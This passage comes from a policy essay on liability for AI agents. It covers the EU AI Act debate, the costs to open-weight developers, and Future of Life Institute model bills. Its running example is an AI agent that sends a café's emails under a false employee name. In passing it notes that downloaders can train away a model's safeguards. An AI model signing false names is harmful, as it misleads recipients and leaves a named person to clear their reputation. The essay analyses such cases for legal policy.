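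European officials have a similar disagreement, but they already have detailed rules and are debating whether those rules need new liability law to support them. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, see gaps after recent incidents. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

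Virkkunen's position is fairly strong for future emails like Mona's, because Article 50 now requires disclosure, but it is weaker for anyone seeking compensation. The Act lets authorities fine a company, but the fine goes to the state. An employee who spent a week clearing their name would need another legal basis to recover anything.

### Open-weight models

Broad developer liability might discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Meta and other opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, made a version of this argument.

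A developer that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, update the model and close a customer's account, but it can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the weights. The customer can also remove the model's safeguards with further training. If that customer's agent then signs false names, the original developer may have had no practical way to stop it.

The effect of liability also depends on whether the developer charges for its model. Suppose that 20,000 businesses use a model and the developer expects to pay an average of $50 a year in damages for each, or $1 million a year in total. A company that sells access can recover that amount by charging each business about $4 more a month. A company that gives the weights away has no customers to charge, so it may keep the model private even if releasing it would benefit the public by much more than $1 million.

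"End" is probably too strong, however. Weights that people have already downloaded would remain available, and developers abroad, from whom an American claimant would struggle to collect, might continue to release new ones. The objection is most serious for universities and small companies, which could not afford even one large judgment.

Legislators can also write narrower rules. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. After an open-weight release, the developer would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later uses and modified versions. Universities, deployers and several other groups would be exempt. A false name on a café's email is not catastrophic, so this bill would not make an open-weight developer liable for it or help the employee.

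The institute's separate product liability bill would treat frontier developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has "substantially altered the model". This partly addresses the objection, because a developer would not automatically be responsible for a copy whose safeguards someone else had removed. Courts would have to decide how much alteration is enough. A café that gave an open-weight model a name, a mailbox and some instructions would have changed what the model did without changing its weights, and the developer would probably remain the manufacturer.

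The objection does not apply to Mona's case, because Google provided Gemini as a service and kept the weights private. It also does not apply to duties on operators, because a café can add a notice to its outgoing mail, or send each draft to the employee named in it, whether it pays for a model or downloads one for free.
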